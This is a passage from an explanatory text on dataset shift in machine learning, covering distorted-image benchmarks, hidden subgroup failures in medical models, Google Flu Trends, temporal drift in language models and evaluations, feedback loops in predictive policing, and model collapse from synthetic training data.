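*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduces six artificial distortions designed to produce images that web collections do not cover. One rebuilds a photograph from tiny unrelated pictures, another breaks it into bent vertical lines, and a third covers it with patches of other images. The test has only 16 broad classes, such as bird and boat. A large model built on CLIP scored 99.8% on the undistorted photographs, but between 24.6% and 88.2% on the distorted ones, depending on the distortion. Fine-tuning it on distorted images raised the lowest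 score to 67.4% and the others to between 80.6% and 97.8%. The distorted images therefore still contained enough information to classify most of them, and the model had lacked experience with the distortions.

Some of the images were hard for people too. Li and colleagues also tested 19 people, who had 2.5 seconds to view each image, and the best models generally matched or beat the best of them. People did better on the most severe version of the vertical lines. The study's 58 models, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are old by the standards of late 2026, but the results already show that models can handle some images outside their training data, and that their failures there are not always worse than people's.

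### Groups on which better models do worse

Effective robustness relies on a pattern called "accuracy on the line", in which models that do better on the original test also do better on the shifted one. The ImageNet test that Recht and colleagues rebuilt is a well-known example. The pattern suggests that a hospital could choose the model that does best on existing data and expect it to do best on its own patients.

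An average can hide large groups in which this fails. Suppose a hospital with 10,000 patients compares two models:

| | Accuracy where trained | 7,500 of the new patients | The other 2,500 | All new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85% | 70% | 90% | 75% |
| Model B | 80% | 72% | 60% | 69% |

Model A is better in both places overall, yet it is worse for three-quarters of the new patients.

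Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such groups in real data. For each dataset, they trained between several hundred and 4,200 models and recorded which shifted examples each model got right. They then looked for the group G of a chosen size that minimises

corr(original accuracy, accuracy on G), calculated across the models

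A negative value means that models with higher original accuracy tend to do worse on G. For chest X-rays, the team trained 1,800 models on four collections to decide whether an image showed any abnormality, and tested them on a fifth collection. The correlation was 0.86 across all 71,433 test images, but −0.60 on a selected group of 55,000 of them, about three-quarters.

*Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an MIT EECS article about the study, states that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst for up to 75% of patients at another. But a correlation of −0.60 describes a tendency across 1,800 models and does not imply that the top model came last or did much worse than the others.

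A more serious worry is that the team chose the groups because the pattern reversed in them. To guard against luck, it measured each reversal on models not used in the search. The reversals also held, though more weakly, when those models had entirely different architectures. The correlation stayed positive in random groups and was close to zero among the images that models most often got wrong, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversal. But the team measured the reversals on the same images it had used to find the groups, so it is unclear how well anyone could predict which new patients belong to the group. The medical records help somewhat, since X-ray models that improved overall did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, and on those with an enlarged central chest.

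The size of the problem varied greatly between datasets. In one dataset, where models train on photographs, paintings and cartoons and are tested on sketches, the largest clearly reversed group contained only 250 of 3,929 images.

It is also uncertain whether foundation models have such reversals. When Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models on the selected groups without further training, all the correlations were positive, ranging from 0.62 to 1.00, with 0.94 for the X-rays. They warn against taking this as evidence of robustness. The models may have trained on these public datasets, or both hospitals' images may have differed equally from their training data. The selection is also a problem because the groups came from other models' failures, as CounterAnimal's photographs did. A fairer test would repeat the search with a large set of foundation models whose training data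 are known.

### Where coverage ends

On one reading of this evidence, the failure is disappearing for users because web data now include most of the images they are likely to submit. Someone who wants a painting identified has no reason to care whether the model generalised from photographs or learned from other paintings. The low failure rates of newer models on ImageNet-R support this reading, as does the benefit of training on several styles.

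The evidence is stronger for the other reading, that the failure persists on images the training data doesn't cover. Removing renditions from the training data more than halved CLIP's accuracy on them, and putting some back restored it. Handwritten digits, doodles and artificial distortions were difficult even when no data had been removed. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP was generally no more robust than standard models except on naturally occurring shifts, which web images are most likely to cover. Dataset shift therefore persists in foundation models, although it affects fewer of the images that people ordinarily use.

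This matters most when a safety case depends on how a model handles rare events, because training data are least likely to cover them. A high score on a test labeled "out-of-distribution" is reassuring only if the developer has checked that the training data contain little similar material. The developer should search for the style, equipment or situation that is supposed to be unfamiliar in the test, because the 2023 experiment showed that searching for duplicates is not enough.

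Users who cannot inspect the training data should compare candidate models on new examples collected where the model will be used, and score groups such as patients with a particular condition separately. They should repeat the comparison after any fine-tuning. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that fine-tuning robust CLIP models on ImageNet reduced their effective robustness, though a good part of it remained. A hospital or company that adapts a model to its own data may therefore lose some of the robustness it chose the model for.

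## Dataset shift over time

Models also go out of date even when people keep using them in the same place for the same purpose. The best-known example is Google Flu Trends, which Google launched in 2008 to estimate the share of US doctor visits for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already published this figure, but only after doctors' reports had come in. Flu Trends used the frequency of 45 search terms instead, so it could produce an estimate as soon as the week ended.

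### Why Google Flu Trends overestimated

Google's engineers chose the search terms for Google Flu Trends from 50 million candidates by how well they matched 1,152 past CDC figures. Some candidates were bound to match by luck or because they also peaked in winter, and the engineers had to weed out searches about high-school basketball. The first version missed the swine-flu pandemic of 2009, which began outside the usual season. Google revised the model that year, but from August 2011 to September 2013 it overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks. In early 2013, its estimate was more than double the CDC's.

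News coverage of a severe flu season may have prompted healthy people to search for symptoms, but that cannot explain two years of errors. Changes to Google's search engine may also have increased flu-related searches. In June 2011 Google announced that it was suggesting additional searches, and in February 2012 that it was listing possible diagnoses for symptoms such as fever and cough. Searches for flu treatments, and for ways to tell flu from a cold, closely tracked the errors of Flu Trends. This correlation does not prove that the changes caused the errors, and outsiders could not test that explanation properly because Google never published the 45 search terms Flu Trends used.

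*Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) argues that the service, which Google closed in 2015, deserves a better reputation. The CDC's first figures for a week are incomplete, so they contain errors too. The mean squared error of Flu Trends was about 33 times that of those first figures in the 2012–13 season, but about 2.5 times outside it. A correction based on the previous three weeks of data cut the error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13, which made Flu Trends more accurate than the CDC's first figures. The searches still contained useful information about flu, but the model needed regular correction against recent data.

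### Facts, language and rules

*Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) defines the three kinds of drift that researchers distinguish. Let X be the input and Y the right answer. In covariate shift, P(X) changes but the right answer to any given input stays the same. In label shift, P(Y) changes, for instance because flu becomes rarer. In concept drift, P(Y | X) changes, so the same input calls for a different answer. Flu Trends suffered from concept drift, because the same number of searches came to indicate less flu.

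For a language model, it is more useful to ask what has changed since training. The model may lack a fact, such as the name of a company's new chief executive, or encounter unfamiliar language, such as new slang. The rule that links the details of a case to the right answer may also have changed, as when a parliament amends a law. An amendment is itself a fact that the model may lack, but the remedy is different. Looking up the current chief executive is enough, but looking up the current law may not be, because a lawyer needs the version that applied on the day in question.

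### Drift in pretraining text

*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) measures drift in three public collections of pretraining text: FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC. All three draw on Common Crawl, an archive of the web, and together they cover 2013 to 2025. In each collection, documents became longer and easier to compress, and the mix of topics and parts of speech moved further from that of 2013 almost every year. The paper also compares documents using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Over the years, the average embedding within a single collection moved roughly as far as the distance between the DCLM and Nemotron averages in 2013.

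Some of this drift comes from how Common Crawl collects pages. The sharpest change in topics came in 2017, when the archive began to cover many more sites. The share of AI-written text appears to have risen since late 2022, years after the drift began.

To find out whether the drift affects models, the team pretrained a separate model with 411 million parameters on each year's text from each collection, and tested it on the other years. They measured each model's loss (lower is better) in predicting the next word. Some years' text is easier to predict than others', so they subtracted the loss of a model trained on the test year itself:

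excess loss = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

Here L(s, t) is the loss of a model trained on text from year s and tested on text from year t. Suppose L(2014, 2020) is 3.1 and L(2020, 2020) is 3.0. The excess loss is 0.1, which means the 2014 model typically gives the right next token about 10% less probability than the 2020 model does.

Excess loss was smallest when the training and test years were adjacent, and it grew smoothly as they got further apart. Testing a model on text from after its training year produced more excess loss than testing it on text from before. This is unsurprising, since people in 2020 still wrote about the events of 2014, but nobody in 2014 could write about those of 2020. Models in use always face the forward shift, from older training data to newer text. But these were small models trained on one year each, so the experiment does not show how much excess loss a large model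 trained on many years would have.

### How evaluation scores age

Thomas and colleagues then tested how well a model's score on examples from one year predicts its score on examples from a later year. They ran 19 open models, counting versions with and without extended reasoning separately, on 12 datasets with dated examples, including news questions, patents, court decisions and software vulnerabilities. The prediction error grew with the gap between the two years.

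They also compared several ways of predicting the next score. The table gives each method's average error in points out of 100. The last column covers a separate set of 28 models on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark that keeps adding new problems.

| Prediction based on | 12 datasets, next year | 12 datasets, next month | LiveCodeBench, next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all past scores | 3.1 | 2.2 | 15.5 |
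| Latest score only | 2.0 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
| Chronos-2, a forecasting model | 1.9 | 1.3 | 8.8 |

Using only the latest yearly score cut the error by about a third, but that is only about one point and will rarely matter. The errors were much larger on LiveCodeBench, where a score from one month earlier was off by about 8 points on average and one from twelve months earlier by about 19.

Old scores can also lead people to choose the wrong model. On a task of sorting scientific papers by subject, Llama-3.1-70B had the best average over past years in each of the 11 years checked, but a Qwen3 model was actually the best in 10 of those 11 years. With monthly data, however, choosing by the latest score found the best model less often than choosing by the long-run average, because most of the latest score's advantage came from ups and downs that all the models shared.

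A test score can become outdated as the data change, even if the model is no less capable. On more recent examples, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Sol and Luna, did worse at identifying which paper a scientific passage cites but better at answering questions about the news. The news questions end in 2020, long before the models' training data do, so events too recent for that data cannot explain the trend. The citation task may have become harder because the options are all the papers that the source cites, and later papers may cite more. Many of the examples given to the open models also predate the end of their training data. These results are therefore better evidence that test scores become outdated than that models do.

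Holzinger and Colletti measured model decay more directly by training models on data up to a given year and testing them on later years. One task was to classify US high-school portraits from 1905 to 2013 as male or female. The accuracy of the best convolutional networks fell from about 93% on their own period to 79% on later ones. Pretrained image models such as CLIP, with a small classifier trained on the portraits, started lower but lost only 8 to 10 points. Pretrained text models also decayed less than most others at predicting star ratings from Amazon reviews. Most models of every kind lost about 3 points at sorting scientific papers, but two pretrained ones lost about 7.

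This result is weaker evidence for foundation models than it seems, because the pretrained models had an advantage. They were trained on large image collections made long after most of the portraits, and those collections probably included the hairstyles of later decades, much as CLIP's training data included drawings. A fair test would pretrain models only on images from before the test period. A small drop also does not make a model good. The network with the smallest drop lost only 7 points, but it started at 69%.

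### What models know near their training cutoff

A model's knowledge thins out gradually instead of stopping abruptly at its training cutoff, the date on which its training data end. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) built 721 multiple-choice questions from changes in medical guidelines. Accuracy on the current recommendations declined steadily as the guidelines got newer, with no sudden drop at the cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in training data because other authors have had less time to cite them.

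Models are also worse at defining words that appeared after their training cutoffs. For *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) collected 4,271 new Korean expressions, one of which joins a syllable from each of three words to mean a sudden awkward silence. Commercial models correctly defined 34.7% of the expressions they were given from before their cutoffs, but only 11.1% of later ones. Five models examined more closely could define only 13–30% of the words from their cutoff year.

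New words probably do less harm than these figures suggest, because people rarely use a word without context. Given one example sentence, the commercial models defined 31.2% of the later expressions. When asked to fill a gap from four options, they chose the right expression 83.3% of the time, although choosing is much easier than defining.

A model's knowledge fades gradually, so a lower score on questions from after its cutoff is weak evidence that the earlier questions leaked. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) found that this common check flagged four leading models on questions they could not have memorised, because every outcome became known after their cutoffs. In *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025), the drop on LiveCodeBench disappeared when a language model rewrote the problems. The paper concludes that the check depends too heavily on how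 the questions are written, but rewriting would also remove the drop if the models had memorised the original wording.

Existing words can also change meaning. "Gammon", for example, went from a kind of ham to a political insult. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models, all now old, on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o's F1 score for hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60. F1 is high only if a model catches most hateful posts with few false alarms. The paper argues that models rely too much on older associations between words.

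However, label shift can explain most of GPT-4o's decline. Another model in the study never correctly flagged a hateful post, and its scores on the harmless ones imply that the share of hateful posts in the sample fell from about 50% to 29%. That change alone would have lowered GPT-4o's score to about 0.64, even if GPT-4o had kept catching the same proportion of hateful posts and wrongly flagging the same proportion of harmless ones.

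### When the law changes

In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) tested models on 312 questions about German law that a language model wrote and legal experts checked. In one question, a landlord gives a tenant notice in February 2025 and the tenant objects by email. The law required a signed letter until 1 January 2025, but an email has been enough since then. A model that learned only the old rule will wrongly answer in the landlord's favor.

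Other questions require the older law. In one, a police officer orders a blood test without a judge's approval in March 2017, a few months before the law changed to allow it. The table shows how often models reached the right outcome with no tools, with web search, and with a system that retrieved only statutes in force on the relevant date.

| Model | Law that applies | No tools | Web search | Statutes filtered by date |
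|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Changed after cutoff | 40.0% | 47.0% | 83.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Changed after cutoff | 24.3% | 63.5% | 83.5% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | Older version | 49.6% | 46.9% | 72.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Older version | 35.4% | 63.7% | 81.4% |

The figures without tools may be somewhat too low, because models were prompted to rely only on the legal texts provided, and there were none. But many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so a model can be right by luck. ChatGPT-5.1 got full marks for its legal reasoning 46% of the time when it had the filtered statutes, but never without tools.

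Web search did not reliably fix the problem. Models using it did much better on cases after October 2014 than on earlier ones, probably because search engines tend to return the current version of a law. Accuracy dropped substantially when the team removed the date filter for some of the questions.

### What web search and new releases repair

Search works much better for plain facts. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) collects 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the training cutoff of GPT-5.6 Luna. Without search, Luna answered 23.3% of open questions correctly. When it used its own search tool, 93.5% of the answers it gave were correct.

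Many of the remaining errors occurred when a model read only the short extracts on the search results page. In one test, dated August 2026, Luna wrongly confirmed that Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive, although Enrique Lores had taken over in March. Luna had searched once and opened no page. Across seven model set-ups, answers were out of date 6.4% of the time when the model opened no page, compared with 1.3% when it cited a page it had opened.

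That comparison could be misleading if models open pages mainly for certain kinds of question, so the team also put the right page directly into the prompt. Gemma 4 31B then accepted no outdated sports claims, down from 14 of 50. The smaller Qwen3-8B still accepted 8 of 49.

Questions that require weighing several sources are harder. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 144 questions about fast-changing subjects. Search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 48.6% to 70.1%. The leading models failed mainly because conflicting pages misled them, even when they had the evidence they needed. Many of the questions came from a dataset whose makers had revised each one until leading models failed, so the error rate in everyday use is probably lower. But search tools helped little on the medical guidelines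 that Guan and colleagues studied, changing accuracy by −3 to +14 points.

Frequent releases bring the training cutoff closer to the present, but a gap remains. GPT-5's training data ended in September 2024, and GPT-5.6 Sol's ended in February 2026. OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-5.6 that July, about five months after the cutoff. Models also tend to have the weakest knowledge of the last months before their cutoff.

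More recent training data helps with some subjects. Thomas and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model to classify software vulnerabilities. Its accuracy on a given year's vulnerabilities was 2.6 points higher on average when the training examples came only from the year before than when the same number came from all earlier years. In pretraining, concentrating on data from the last five years usually helped with general web text and medical papers, but not with scientific preprints.

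### How long a safety evaluation stays valid

Dataset shift over time persists in foundation models, which can keep applying a relation that no longer holds, as Google Flu Trends did. The harm depends on what has changed. Search fixes most errors about plain facts, and context partly makes up for unfamiliar words. Changed rules are the most serious problem, because a search may return the wrong version and an answer based on the old rule can sound as confident as a correct one. Supplying the law in force on the relevant date corrects many of these errors.

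All three kinds of change can affect a safety evaluation. Suppose a company tests whether its model refuses to help with cyberattacks. Within a year, researchers will have discovered new vulnerabilities, attackers will use new terms, and the company may have changed its policy on which security work to allow. The original test score may then not show how the model handles new requests.

Age alone does not make a test useless. *Still Fresh?* (2026) reports that documents from 2025 could still answer questions that people had asked in 2023 and 2024 about LangChain, a software toolkit, even though its makers had moved some features elsewhere. A developer therefore needs to measure how quickly its own tests go stale. It should publish each safety score with the dates of the test examples, the training cutoff and the test run, and set a rule for when the score expires. Let s be the score, m the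 minimum acceptable score, and d(a) a drop that 95% of past scores stayed within over a months. The score supports continued use only while

s − d(a) ≥ m

Suppose a filter must catch 90% of dangerous requests and caught 96% in testing. If past scores dropped by up to 4 points in six months and 8 points in a year, the developer can rely on the test result for six months but not for a year. A developer without such records should rerun the test on newly written examples every few months until it has built up its own. It should also recheck the reference answers, because Hu and colleagues found that 76% of the annotation errors in their data came from answers that had since changed.

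Each rerun should include some of the old examples. If the score drops only on the new ones, the requests have probably changed or become harder. If it drops on both, the cause is more likely a change in the model or its tools. An old score should stop counting as soon as the model or search tool changes, however recent the test, because changes to Google's own search engine probably helped make Flu Trends unreliable.

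## Feedback loops in training data

If Google's search suggestions did produce extra flu searches, the company's own software changed the data its flu model used. Predictive policing can create a more direct loop, because the model's forecasts help decide which crimes enter its next training set. Police patrol where the records show the most crime, and they record the crimes they come across. An area with more patrols can therefore have more recorded crimes even if no more crime happens there.

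### Drug crime in Oakland

PredPol, a widely used policing program from 2011, adapts a model of earthquake aftershocks. It divides a city into squares 500 feet across and estimates the crime rate in square r at time t as

λᵣ(t) = μᵣ + Σ θω exp(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μᵣ is the square's background rate and the sum runs over its past recorded crimes, at times tᵢ. The constant θ sets how much each crime raises the risk of another, and ω sets how fast that effect fades. The program's only inputs are police records, so it predicts where police will record crime, which may differ from where crime happens.

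Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, ran the PredPol predictive policing algorithm on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. They estimated actual drug use from a national health survey and a simulated population that matched the city's. Estimated use was fairly even across Oakland, but two clusters of mostly non-white, low-income neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

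That result shows an algorithm copying an existing bias. To create a feedback loop, Lum and Isaac increased recorded crime by 20% wherever the algorithm sent patrols, and fed the extra records back into it. Over a simulated year, the algorithm predicted with increasing confidence that most crime was in the squares it had targeted.

The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation shows what happens if patrols find more crime but not whether they do. Critics also objected that PredPol does not forecast drug crime. Lum replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, that the loop does not depend on the type of crime or on the estimates of drug use, and that even records that were representative at first would stop being so. This is correct if patrols add records, but how many they add surely depends on the crime. People tend to report a burglary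 whether or not a patrol is nearby, whereas drug possession seldom enters the records unless an officer finds it.

### The urn model

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the problem with one officer, two areas and an urn. The urn holds a red ball for every recorded crime in area A and a black ball for every recorded crime in area B. Each day, a ball is drawn at random and put back, and its colour determines which area the officer visits. The officer finds a crime there with a probability equal to the area's crime rate, and if so adds another ball of the same colour.

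If the two areas have equal crime rates, the share of red balls settles at a random value drawn from a Beta(r, b) distribution, where r and b are the starting numbers of red and black balls. If the urn starts with one of each, every final split is equally likely, and chance events in the first few days largely determine the result. If it starts with 60 red and 40 black, the red share will probably settle between 50% and 70%. The initial imbalance tends to last because each area's records grow in proportion to the officer's visits, so the officer can't learn from them that the crime rates are equal.

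If the crime rates differ, the next recorded crime comes from A with probability

n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

where n_A and n_B are the current numbers of balls and λ_A and λ_B are the crime rates. The area with more crime gains slightly more than its share each time, and the advantage compounds. With rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, the share of patrols going to B approaches 100%, although B has only 52% of the crime.

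With rates this similar and 100 starting records in each area, officers would have to record about 300,000 crimes before B's share of patrols reached even two-thirds. The loop runs faster if the rates differ more or if the program discards old records, as PredPol does. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland neighbourhoods with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and gave each record a 1% chance of disappearing every round. Over 1,000 simulated days, the first neighbourhood ended up with essentially all the patrols, although it had only 56.7% of the incidents.

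Crimes reported by the public weaken the loop because they enter the records regardless of where officers are. Ensign and colleagues stress that these reports do not eliminate the error. By their formula, though, giving reports and patrol discoveries equal weight would send the first neighbourhood about 60% of patrols instead of 56.7%. In this urn model, patrols therefore end up almost entirely in one area only if nearly all the data come from patrols. PredPol may be more vulnerable to the loop, because in the team's simulations it still seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reported crimes.

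Their correction is to discard some of the crimes that patrols discover. If 90% of patrols go to A, the department keeps only 10% of the discoveries from A and 90% of those from B. When a share p of patrols goes to A, the chances of adding a record on a given day are

A: p × λ_A × (1 − p)

B: (1 − p) × λ_B × p

The factor p(1 − p) is the same in both, so new records accumulate in the ratio of the true crime rates. The corrected urn settled on the right split in simulations, and a corrected version of PredPol fluctuated around it. A department could also keep every record but give less weight to those from heavily patrolled areas.

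The correction works only if officers discover crime at its true rate, residents report it at its true rate and the department knows which records came from patrols. The condition about residents is doubtful. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá in which models trained on victims' reports predicted too few hot spots in districts where victims reported a smaller share of crimes. Reweighting patrol records would not correct that error. The urn model also omits any effect of patrols on the crime rate, though police send them to reduce it.

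### Evidence from police departments

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed a randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 target areas chosen either by an algorithm or by a human analyst, without knowing which. The targeted crimes were burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims usually report. The ethnic mix of those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Officers made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's target areas as in the analysts', but those areas also had more crime, and arrests per crime were no higher.

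The trial was a poor test for a feedback loop. Human analysts may share the algorithm's biases. Because days were randomly assigned to the algorithm or the analysts, the analysts would also have had access to any extra records from the algorithm's patrols. The news outlet The Markup (2021) points out that PredPol's founders conducted the research.

The Markup and Gizmodo examined 5.9 million PredPol predictions for 38 US cities and counties. The predictions fell most heavily on neighbourhoods with more Black, Latino and low-income residents. But in the 11 departments that supplied arrest data, arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same on days with a prediction as on days without one. A feedback loop requires predictions to generate extra records, and the arrest data show no sign of that. Officers may have ignored the predictions, but this is hard to check because nearly every department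 refused to release data on how its officers responded.

*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) measures the effects of patrols directed by PredPol. In November 2019, a large US jurisdiction added two types of burglary to PredPol's inputs, which changed the squares that officers were told to patrol. PredPol kept calculating the old squares in the background, so Jabri could compare similar squares with and without the extra patrols. The patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 crimes per 1,000 targeted squares. There was weaker evidence that recorded traffic incidents increased.

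For serious crimes, the feedback loop seems to limit itself, because patrols lead to fewer recorded crimes, which lowers the forecast. Traffic offences could produce a runaway loop, but they were not inputs to these forecasts.

Police can create feedback loops without a sophisticated algorithm. In a 300-day simulation of Baltimore, Semsar and colleagues found such a loop in ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers wherever recorded crime is densest. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate on average over that period, but its bias grew faster. In some versions of the simulation, the extra patrols went to White neighbourhoods.

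The mathematics of the runaway loop is sound, but none of these studies shows such a loop in a deployed system. A long-term test of the early programs is now unlikely. The law professor Andrew Ferguson reports in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025) that many of them have ended or been redesigned, although police departments still use data to forecast crime.

### Predictions that change what they predict

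*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) credits Perdomo and colleagues with the general theory, which they published in 2020 under the name performative prediction. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results when people act on the predictions of model θ. A model θ* is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces:

θ* = the θ that minimises E[loss(θ; z)], with z drawn from D(θ*)

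A stable model can be badly wrong about the world, even though retraining it on new data leaves it unchanged and so can seem to confirm it. In the urn model, sending every patrol to B is stable because all new records then come from B, as predicted.

### Model collapse

Language models can affect their successors' training data more directly, by writing it. People post a model's output on the web, and developers collect web text to train the next model. (User ratings create another loop during post-training.) Shumailov et al. (2024) studied an extreme version of the web-text loop in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement dataset, fine-tuned the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Rare patterns disappeared and the text deteriorated. By the ninth generation, a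 prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept 10% of the original data in every generation, the decline was much smaller.

A bell curve shows how this can happen without any mistake by the modeller. Draw n values from a normal distribution with variance σ², fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, draw n values from the new one, and repeat. The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. Since that mean lies closer to the sample than the true mean does, the variance comes out slightly too small on average:

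E[fitted variance] = (1 − 1/n) σ²

With 100 values, each generation multiplies the expected variance by 0.99. After 100 generations, 0.99¹⁰⁰ or about 37% of it remains.

Most chains keep less variance than this average, because a few with unusually high variance pull it up. The median chain keeps only about 13% of its original variance. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n, the textbook correction, stops the average from shrinking but still leaves the median at about 36%. The median shrinks because random rises and falls multiply, so a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original. The centre of the distribution also drifts, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation.

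Larger samples make the process much slower. With a million values per generation, the expected variance falls by only 0.01% in 100 generations. Language models train on trillions of tokens, which protects common patterns but not rare ones. If a dialect word appears three times on average in each generation's data, it has about a 5% chance (e⁻³) of being absent from any given generation. A model trained without the word may never produce it, and if it doesn't, later generations can't learn the word from its output.

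### Adding synthetic data instead of replacing real data

Developers do not delete the old web each time they train a model. Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued in 2024 that this changes the outcome, and proved it for linear regression. In their setting, a model predicts a number from d inputs using T examples per generation. The first generation's examples are real. In later generations, the previous model supplies the answers, with random noise of variance σ² added. If each new batch replaces the last, the expected test error after n generations is

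n × σ²d / (T − d − 1)

which grows without limit. If each new batch joins all the earlier ones, the error is at most

(π²/6) × σ²d / (T − d − 1)

or about 1.64 times the first model's error, however many generations follow. The nth batch is only 1/n of the accumulated data, so its noise shifts the model 1/n as far and adds 1/n² as much squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6.

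For example, with 100 inputs, 1,101 examples per generation and a noise variance of 1, the first model's error is 0.1. After 100 generations, the error is 10 if new data replaces old data and at most 0.164 if the data accumulates. Training on 100 batches of real data would have reduced it to about 0.001. Accumulation therefore prevents a large increase in error in this setting, but synthetic examples are still less useful than real ones.

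Dohmatob and colleagues focus on that lost benefit in their work on "strong model collapse". They argue that even a small share of synthetic data can stop larger datasets from yielding better models. Regression shows why. Suppose a share p of the examples comes from a generator whose own squared error is e. With unlimited data, the new model ends up a fraction p of the way from the truth to the generator, which leaves an error of

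p² × e

With 10% synthetic data and a generator error of 0.1, the error cannot fall below 0.001, the level that about 100,000 real examples would reach in the case above. With 1% synthetic data, the floor is 0.00001, the level that about ten million real examples would reach. A small synthetic share therefore matters mainly when the dataset is very large, as it is in pretraining. *Position* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2026) uses the theory of Dohmatob and colleagues to give an example in which cutting the error tenfold would take ten times as much data if all of it were real, but a hundred times as much if 10% were synthetic.

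The two results are compatible because Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether models get worse from one generation to the next, whereas Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether a larger dataset still brings the usual improvement. The second result also requires that the synthetic share and the generator's errors stay fixed as the dataset grows, and that the model cannot discount synthetic examples. A developer who removes wrong answers or uses a better generator makes those conditions less likely to hold.

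Both theories assume that a single family of models trains on its own output, but real developers also train on text from their rivals' models. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent this as a network with an arrow from each model to those that learn from it. Under their assumptions, a model that trains only on its own output collapses, and so does any model that keeps learning from it, even one that also learns from a reliable source. Errors stay under control if every model's data can be traced back to a stable source, such as human writing. Developers therefore also need to know how the models whose output they use were trained.

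### Pretraining on synthetic text

Experiments on realistic pretraining data give mixed results. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters on as many as 200 billion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model produced two main kinds of synthetic text: web pages rewritten in clearer English or as questions and answers, and new "textbooks" on topics from the web.

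| Training data | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| Rewritten pages only | No faster |
| One-third rewritten pages, two-thirds web text | Same loss 5–10 times faster at larger data budgets |
| Textbooks only | Notably higher loss |
| Two-thirds textbooks, one-third web text | Worse |
| One-third textbooks, two-thirds web text | Better after about 20 billion tokens |

Kang and colleagues found no sign of collapse with rewritten pages, but they report that the textbook mixtures followed the pattern the theory predicts. A likely reason is that a rewritten page keeps the information in a human document, while a textbook draws mostly on information already in the generator.

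The speed-up may be large partly because it was measured against unfiltered web text, whereas developers normally remove much of the worst material. The experiment also covered only one generation, with a known generator and a controlled mixture. It is good evidence that deliberately chosen synthetic text can help, but it cannot show what happens after ten generations of uncontrolled mixing.

### AI-written text on the web

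AI-written text is already mixing into training data in an uncontrolled way. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that AI produced roughly 30% of the content on the internet as of 2025. Thomas and colleagues ran an AI-text detector on two pretraining collections, FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC. The estimated probability that a document was AI-written stayed flat until ChatGPT's release in November 2022, then rose sharply. The frequency of phrases typical of chatbots, such as "rich tapestry", followed the same trend.

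The timing makes the increase credible, but the exact share is uncertain. Detectors make mistakes, and people may have picked up some of the phrases that chatbots often use. The share on the web can also differ from the share in a training set, since developers filter pages for quality.

Jarvis and colleagues worry most about communities with little text online. Suppose websites publish 90 million words of machine-written text in each of two languages. That text would make up less than 0.1% of the total in a language with 100 billion words of human writing online, but 90% in a language with 10 million. A model for the smaller language might learn mostly from another model's errors, and its speakers may not be able to afford to collect more human text. This argument is theoretical and does not measure decline in a particular language, but it is plausible because the mathematics of collapse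 predicts that rare material disappears first.

### Has the loop appeared in practice?

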